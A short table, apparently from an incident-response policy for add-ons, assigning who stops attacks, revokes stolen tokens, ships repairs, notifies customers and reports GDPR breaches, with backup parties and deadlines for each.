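| Stop a confirmed attack | Developer | Host, by disabling the add-on if the developer does not respond | 24 hours |
| Revoke stolen tokens | The provider of the account they open | Developer, by alerting every provider whose tokens it held | Four hours after learning of the theft |
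| Release a lasting repair | Developer | Model vendor and host, by changing the parts only they control | 28 days, excluding time in the store's review queue |
| Tell customers about an attack | Developer | Host, by showing a message in its product | 24 hours after confirming the attack |
| Report a personal data breach to the regulator | Customer | Developer, by supplying the facts as it learns them | 72 hours after the customer becomes aware, under the GDPR |
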